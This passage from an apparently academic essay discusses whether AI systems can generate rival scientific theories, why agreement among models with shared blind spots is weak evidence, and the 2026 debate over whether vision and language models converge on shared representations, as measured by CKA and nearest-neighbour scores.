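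Spelda and Stritecky also set aside empirically equivalent theories and acknowledge that these networks always leave out some possibilities, though training several different networks can cover more of them. One of their examples comes closer to what realists need, because its network generated new members of a class of physical theories. But physicists had already defined that class, as they had for the automatically generated models of inflation.

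Searching a known class can still be valuable. In *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery*, Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) report that a system called Denario identified the hidden symmetries that keep some modified theories of gravity mathematically well behaved. They expect AI to explore families of theories much faster than people can, but leave creating new kinds of theory to human scientists.

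*The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge* (2026) suggests that AI could also revisit ideas that scientists abandoned. An AI's training data include forgotten theories and mathematical methods, and it could try each of them on current problems. This might help with rival hypotheses that scientists know of but undervalue, as Darwin undervalued Galton's, but not with a theory that nobody has written down.

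None of this work has yet produced a serious rival to an established theory. That gives realists little reason for more confidence, though a search that covered the possibilities well and still found no rival would. *Machine Learning and the Future of Realism* raises the possibility that machine learning will instead lead to the triumph of anti-realism. If scientists can get good predictions from patterns in data, they may have less need for theories about what lies behind those patterns.

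### Agreement that comes from a shared blind spot

AI systems that consider few alternatives may agree more easily, because they never encounter the hypotheses they would disagree about. But their agreement is then weaker evidence that they are right.

Suppose an AI system endorses a theory with probability 0.9 if the theory is true, and with probability 0.3 if it is false, because the system sometimes misses the correct rival. One endorsement favours the theory by 3 to 1. If five systems make their mistakes independently, five endorsements favour it by 3⁵, or 243, to 1. If all five miss the same rivals and always give the same answer, their agreement still favours the theory by only 3 to 1.

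Averaging many AI-assisted measurements has the same problem. Bao and colleagues model each study's estimate as the sum of the true value, an error that all the studies share, and an error of its own. Suppose the true effect is zero, the shared error is 0.2 and the individual errors typically have a size of 1. The average of 10,000 studies will be very close to 0.2, with an uncertainty of only about 0.01, so the extra studies make the wrong answer look more certain.

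The systems tested so far show some evidence of shared blind spots. All seven models missed the complex formulas, so switching to another of the seven would not have helped. All 26 models in the other study proposed too few negative hypotheses, and models from one company were no more alike than models from different companies. Choosing systems from several companies may therefore provide less independence than it seems to. But the reasoning models' ideas differed from one another, so agreement among them may be stronger evidence than agreement among the chat models.

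*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends giving AI systems different data, priors and search methods. *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) separates the search for hypotheses from the choice among them. A small language model generates many candidates, and a larger one selects a main hypothesis and some alternatives. The system then looks for experiments for which the candidates predict different results.

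Sometimes no available experiment can separate the candidates. Suppose the force between two bodies equals a constant multiplied by both of their electric charges. If all the experiments use the same pair of bodies, doubling the constant and halving one charge leaves every measurement unchanged. *LLM-IDEA* (Shetty and Braga-Neto, 2026) describes a program that detects such cases. An AI system can then change the kind of experiment or report that the candidates can't be separated, instead of searching further.

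They also applied it to DiscoverPhysics, a test in which AI systems investigate simulated worlds with invented laws. In two of the worlds, an AI system could get full marks for its explanation only by making a distinction that no permitted experiment could reveal. All 15 AI entries that predicted the motion accurately in those worlds failed the explanation part, compared with five of nine in worlds where experiments could settle the answer. In the first two worlds, the test had therefore failed AI systems for not giving an explanation that the evidence could not determine.

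## Measurements of similarity between large trained models

Researchers can also look for convergence by giving two trained models the same inputs and comparing how each model arranges them internally. They can do this without asking the models for hypotheses, and it works on models with billions of parameters, far larger than the physics networks described earlier. But the comparison measures only how similar the arrangements are, not which theory either model has learned.

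### Neighbours and distances

A model represents an input as a list of numbers, which we can treat as a point in space. To compare two models, researchers compare the relations among each model's points rather than the individual numbers, because the lists may differ in length and their entries may stand for different things.

One method finds each item's k nearest neighbours in each model and calculates what share of them the two models have in common. The average over all items is the *mutual nearest-neighbour score*. Other methods use all the distances at once. The best known is *centred kernel alignment* (CKA). If X and Y are tables of the two models' points, with one row per item and the average row subtracted, then

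CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. CKA equals 1 only if every distance in one model is the same multiple of the corresponding distance in the other.

Suppose two models arrange four items at these distances:

| Pair | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 1 | 9 |
| Car and truck | 1 | 9 |
| Either animal and either vehicle | 10 | 10 |

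Every item has the same nearest neighbour in both models, so the neighbour score with k = 1 is 1. But in model A a cat is ten times as far from a car as from a dog, while in model B it is only slightly farther from the car than from the dog, and the CKA between the two models is 0.73.

Researchers compare a vision model with a language model by giving the vision model pictures and the language model their captions.

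### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) proposed that neural networks with different data and training goals are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality". The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners who see only shadows on the wall of a cave. The training data are the shadows, and the networks supposedly recover the world that casts them.

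Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models and found that those which did well on more tasks were more alike. They then compared language models with vision models on 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia, using the 10 nearest neighbours of each item (k = 10). The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision models. The highest score was only about 0.16 out of a possible 1, compared with 10/1,023, or about 0.01, for random neighbours. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 was noise or a real difference.

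"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect different models' representations to converge. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and networks are biased toward simple fits. The paper also proves a result for an idealized world in which each event has exactly one picture and one description. Certain networks trained to predict which observations occur close together in time learn how much more often each pair occurs together than chance would predict. These values are the same for pictures and descriptions, so both kinds of network learn the same similarities between events.

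Real captions leave out most of a picture, and Huh and colleagues concede that it is hard to see what picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models become similar but argues that representations can't converge to a set of shared statistics, because such a set is not itself a representation.

### Scores that chance can produce

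*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, February 2026) argued that part of the apparent convergence came from how researchers measured it.

Suppose we shuffle model B's labels for the four items at random, so that "cat" may refer to the point for the truck. Over all possible shuffles, the average CKA between models A and B is still 0.57. For two copies of model A, with one shuffled, the average is 0.34. For two copies of model B it is 0.96, because B's points are all nearly the same distance apart and shuffling hardly changes the pattern. The average neighbour score is 1/3 in every case. So the chance level of CKA depends on how many directions a model spreads its points over, and wider models tend to spread them over more. The chance level of the neighbour score depends only on k and the number of items.

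Depth can also inflate similarity scores. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score, so a high score is more likely to occur by chance when the models have more layers.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both. They shuffled the pairing of pictures and captions many times, recorded the highest score across layers each time, and set a threshold c that only about 5 percent of the shuffles exceeded. The calibrated score is (s − c)/(1 − c), where s is the original score. If s is below c, the calibrated score is zero.

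Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the neighbour score stayed near 0.85. The models did not agree on distances even among close neighbours. The team therefore proposed the *Aristotelian representation hypothesis*, that capable models converge on which items are near each other, but not on how near they are.

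### Broad categories and fine distinctions

Two months later, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) criticised the neighbour score in *Back into Plato's Cave*, pointing out that 1,024 pictures is a sparse collection. If it contains only two cars, each will probably be the other's nearest neighbour in any competent model. In a collection of millions, a car's nearest neighbour in a vision model may be a car in the same pose, while in a language model it may be a caption about the same make of car.

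When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection to 15 million items, the score for one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008 with k = 10. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. When they kept k at 1 percent of the collection, the score between pictures and text also stayed stable. They concluded that vision and language models share broad categories but arrange the details differently. Longer captions brought the models closer only up to about 100 to 250 words.

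They also found that recent language models that did better on reasoning tests were no more similar to vision models than their predecessors were. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) partly disputes this, reporting that the trend toward greater similarity continues in newer models when the captions are informative enough. It agrees that scores between pictures and text remain far below scores within either.

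### Relations and distances at two scales

Gröger and colleagues had compared a local measure of relations, the neighbour score, with global measures that depend on distances. Either the scale (local or global) or the quantity measured (relations or distances) could explain why one trend survived and the other did not. In September, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tested the missing combinations.

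The global measure of relations compares two models' *minimum spanning trees*. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links that connects all the items with the least total length. For the four items, the tree is cat–dog, car–truck and one link between an animal and a vehicle. The score is the share of links that the two models' trees have in common. After calibration, this score generally rose with model size and ranked the 204 pairs in almost the same order as the neighbour score, with a rank correlation of 0.968.

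They then required the shared links to match in length too. After putting the models' distances on a common scale, they gave each shared link a weight of exp(−|ln(a/b)|/t), where a and b are its lengths in the two models and t is the tolerance. If one length is 10 percent greater, the link counts for 0.91 when t = 1, for 0.39 when t = 0.1, and for almost nothing when t = 0.01. The table shows how much of the original score remained.

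| Tolerance t | Neighbours | Tree links |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

A stricter rule lowers the score of any imperfect match, so the drop in scores alone proves little. But the tendency of larger models to score higher also weakened at both scales. You and colleagues concluded that models converge on relations, both locally and globally, and much less on distances.

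### Whether calibration removed the trend

Shi, Han and colleagues challenged both conclusions in *From Plato to Aristotle* (October 2026). A minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. In the toy example, these are two of the three links. In the real comparisons, they made up about 88 percent of the links the trees shared, so the tree score mostly repeats the neighbour score. The remaining links matched more often than chance would predict, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that they matched better in larger models.

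They object to the threshold that Gröger and colleagues use. The layers with the highest chance level largely determine it, and these may not be the layers that produced the best real score. For example, if a small pair of models has a best score of 0.30 and a threshold of 0.10, its calibrated score is 0.22. If a larger pair has a best score of 0.40 and a threshold of 0.30, its calibrated score is 0.14. The original score rose with size, but the calibrated score fell because the threshold rose more than the original score did.

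Shi and colleagues found this pattern in three of four families of language models. The table gives the rank correlation between a model's size and its CKA with vision models.

| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When they compared fixed layers, either in the middle or at the end of each model, calibration did not reverse the trend in any family. Global convergence is therefore an open question again. Two of the families had only three model sizes each, too few to establish a reliable trend.

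They also found that the trends at BLOOMZ's middle layer reversed without the clipping of extreme values that Huh and colleagues had applied before comparing models. The trend went from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for the neighbour score. This should worry everyone in the dispute, because even the neighbour trend, which had survived calibration, can depend on a technical choice.

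Shi and colleagues also argue that enlarging a collection while keeping k fixed tests finer distinctions, which explains at least part of the collapse that Koepke and colleagues found. Koepke and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion. Both groups agree that neighbour scores are comparable across collections only if k is a similar share of the items in each.

### What similar geometry leaves open

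Even a perfect score would not show that two models encode the same theory. Copernicus's and Tycho's systems agree on all the distances between the Sun and planets, but differ on whether the Earth moves. If one model represented these bodies by their positions in Copernicus's system and another by their positions in Tycho's, the neighbour score and the CKA would both be 1.

A low score doesn't show that theories differ either. If one model stores height in metres and another in centimetres, while both store weight in kilograms, an item's nearest neighbours may differ between the models even though the information is the same. Similarity scores therefore don't measure whether one model's variables determine another's, which is the subject of the theorems about natural latents.

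Landau and Keren raise the philosopher Jerry Fodor's problem about what representations refer to. Suppose an internal state becomes active when a model sees a dog, and also when it sees a horse in poor light. The state might represent dogs, with occasional mistakes, or it might represent anything that is a dog or a dimly lit horse. Two models that both confuse the animals will look similar, but we can't tell from their similarity which description is right. Landau and Keren recommend studying how the rest of the network uses the state.

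Models can also be alike on problems they get wrong. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) gave 800 reasoning problems to 16 language models. Among the 14 smaller models, the average CKA was 0.897 on problems that most of them failed and 0.830 on problems that most of them solved. The neighbour score showed the same pattern except in mathematics, where similarity was greater on the easier problems. If models became alike only by getting closer to the truth, they should be most alike on the problems they solve.

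Usama and Chang also found a higher CKA between untrained networks (0.864) than between trained ones (0.612). The untrained networks have random weights and have learned nothing about the world, so their similarity must come from their design, the inputs or chance. The scores are uncalibrated, so chance may account for much of the similarity.

In their *Umwelt representation hypothesis*, Bosch and colleagues link similarity between systems to overlapping demands, which include a system's data and design as well as its senses and goals. An *Umwelt* is the world as a particular organism perceives it. A bee sees ultraviolet patterns on flowers but not red, and Bosch and colleagues doubt that a bigger brain and more data would give it human representations. They expect differences between systems to be systematic and often useful, whereas on the Platonic view, as they describe it, differences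 are errors that should shrink as systems improve. Conventionally trained vision networks, for instance, rely more on texture and less on shape than people do.

Partial agreement between vision and language models fits the Umwelt hypothesis well, but almost any mixture of agreement and disagreement would fit it too, unless someone measures beforehand how much the systems' circumstances overlap.

In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict what would happen next in five simulated environments, such as a maze and a table with an object to push. The prediction networks had the same design, but each received its pictures through a different vision network. Those connected to transformer-based vision networks generally grew more alike during training, while one connected to an older type, a convolutional network, stayed different.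 A supporter of the Umwelt hypothesis can attribute this to the difference in design. A Platonist can answer that the network that stayed different also planned worst in four of the five environments, so it may not have learned enough.

### Agreement between pictures and text

Shared training data is the most obvious explanation for similarity between language models, since most of them learn from the same web pages. It works less well for a vision model trained on pictures and a language model trained on text, because they have almost no training data directly in common. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) makes this argument, which is the best one for convergence. It also reports near-zero similarity between untrained networks, using a measure based on the displacements between points, so a shared design can't explain the match between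 trained vision and language models.

*Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (2026) describes a harder test. Its method matched a vision model's representations with a language model's without seeing any correct pairs of pictures and captions, much like aligning two unlabelled maps by their shapes. On average, about 15 percent of the candidates came closer than the true match, compared with 50 percent for random matching. The method then sorted pictures into the ten categories of CIFAR-10 with 47.4 percent accuracy, compared with 10 percent for guessing. It recovered broad structure rather than exact pairs, as Koepke and colleagues would expect, but even that would be very unlikely if the two models arranged their representations in unrelated ways.

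So something outside the networks probably causes much of the similarity. It could be the structure of the world. It could also be people, who choose what to photograph and write about, and use the same categories for both. A vision model and a language model could both place cats near dogs because the animals are alike, or because people keep both as pets and photograph and describe them in similar settings. The existing comparisons don't distinguish between these explanations.

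### What a decisive measurement would vary

A better experiment would change one possible cause of similarity at a time. *Reading Between the Layers* (2026) does this in part. It compares vision models with 300 million and 2 billion parameters that were trained on the same 2 billion images, so they differ only in size. Its largest model, with 7 billion parameters, was also trained on four times as many images, so the effect of size can't be separated from the effect of data. The paper finds that the training objective strongly affects how well vision models match language.

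Training data is the hardest cause of similarity to vary, and *Displacement Geometry* concedes that nobody can get completely independent data for models at the current scale. Researchers would have to train models for the purpose, perhaps one on people's photographs and another on readings from automatic sensors, and also vary the models' designs, senses and tasks. If the models stayed similar as these differences grew, that would favour the Platonic hypothesis, whereas a decline in similarity would favour the Umwelt hypothesis. The order of training may matter too, since *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) found that small image networks with matching accuracy kept different representations after 50,000 further training updates in common.

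Before seeing any results, the researchers would need to choose the layers, the preprocessing, the share of items that count as neighbours and the correction for chance, because these choices changed the trends so much in 2026.

Researchers would also need controls with known answers, such as the small networks that learned orbits either as ellipses or as the result of forces. If a similarity score can't distinguish the two kinds of network, a high score between two frontier models is poor evidence that they share a theory. Researchers could then alter the simulated world, for example by doubling the star's mass, and check whether models with similar representations still make the same forecasts.
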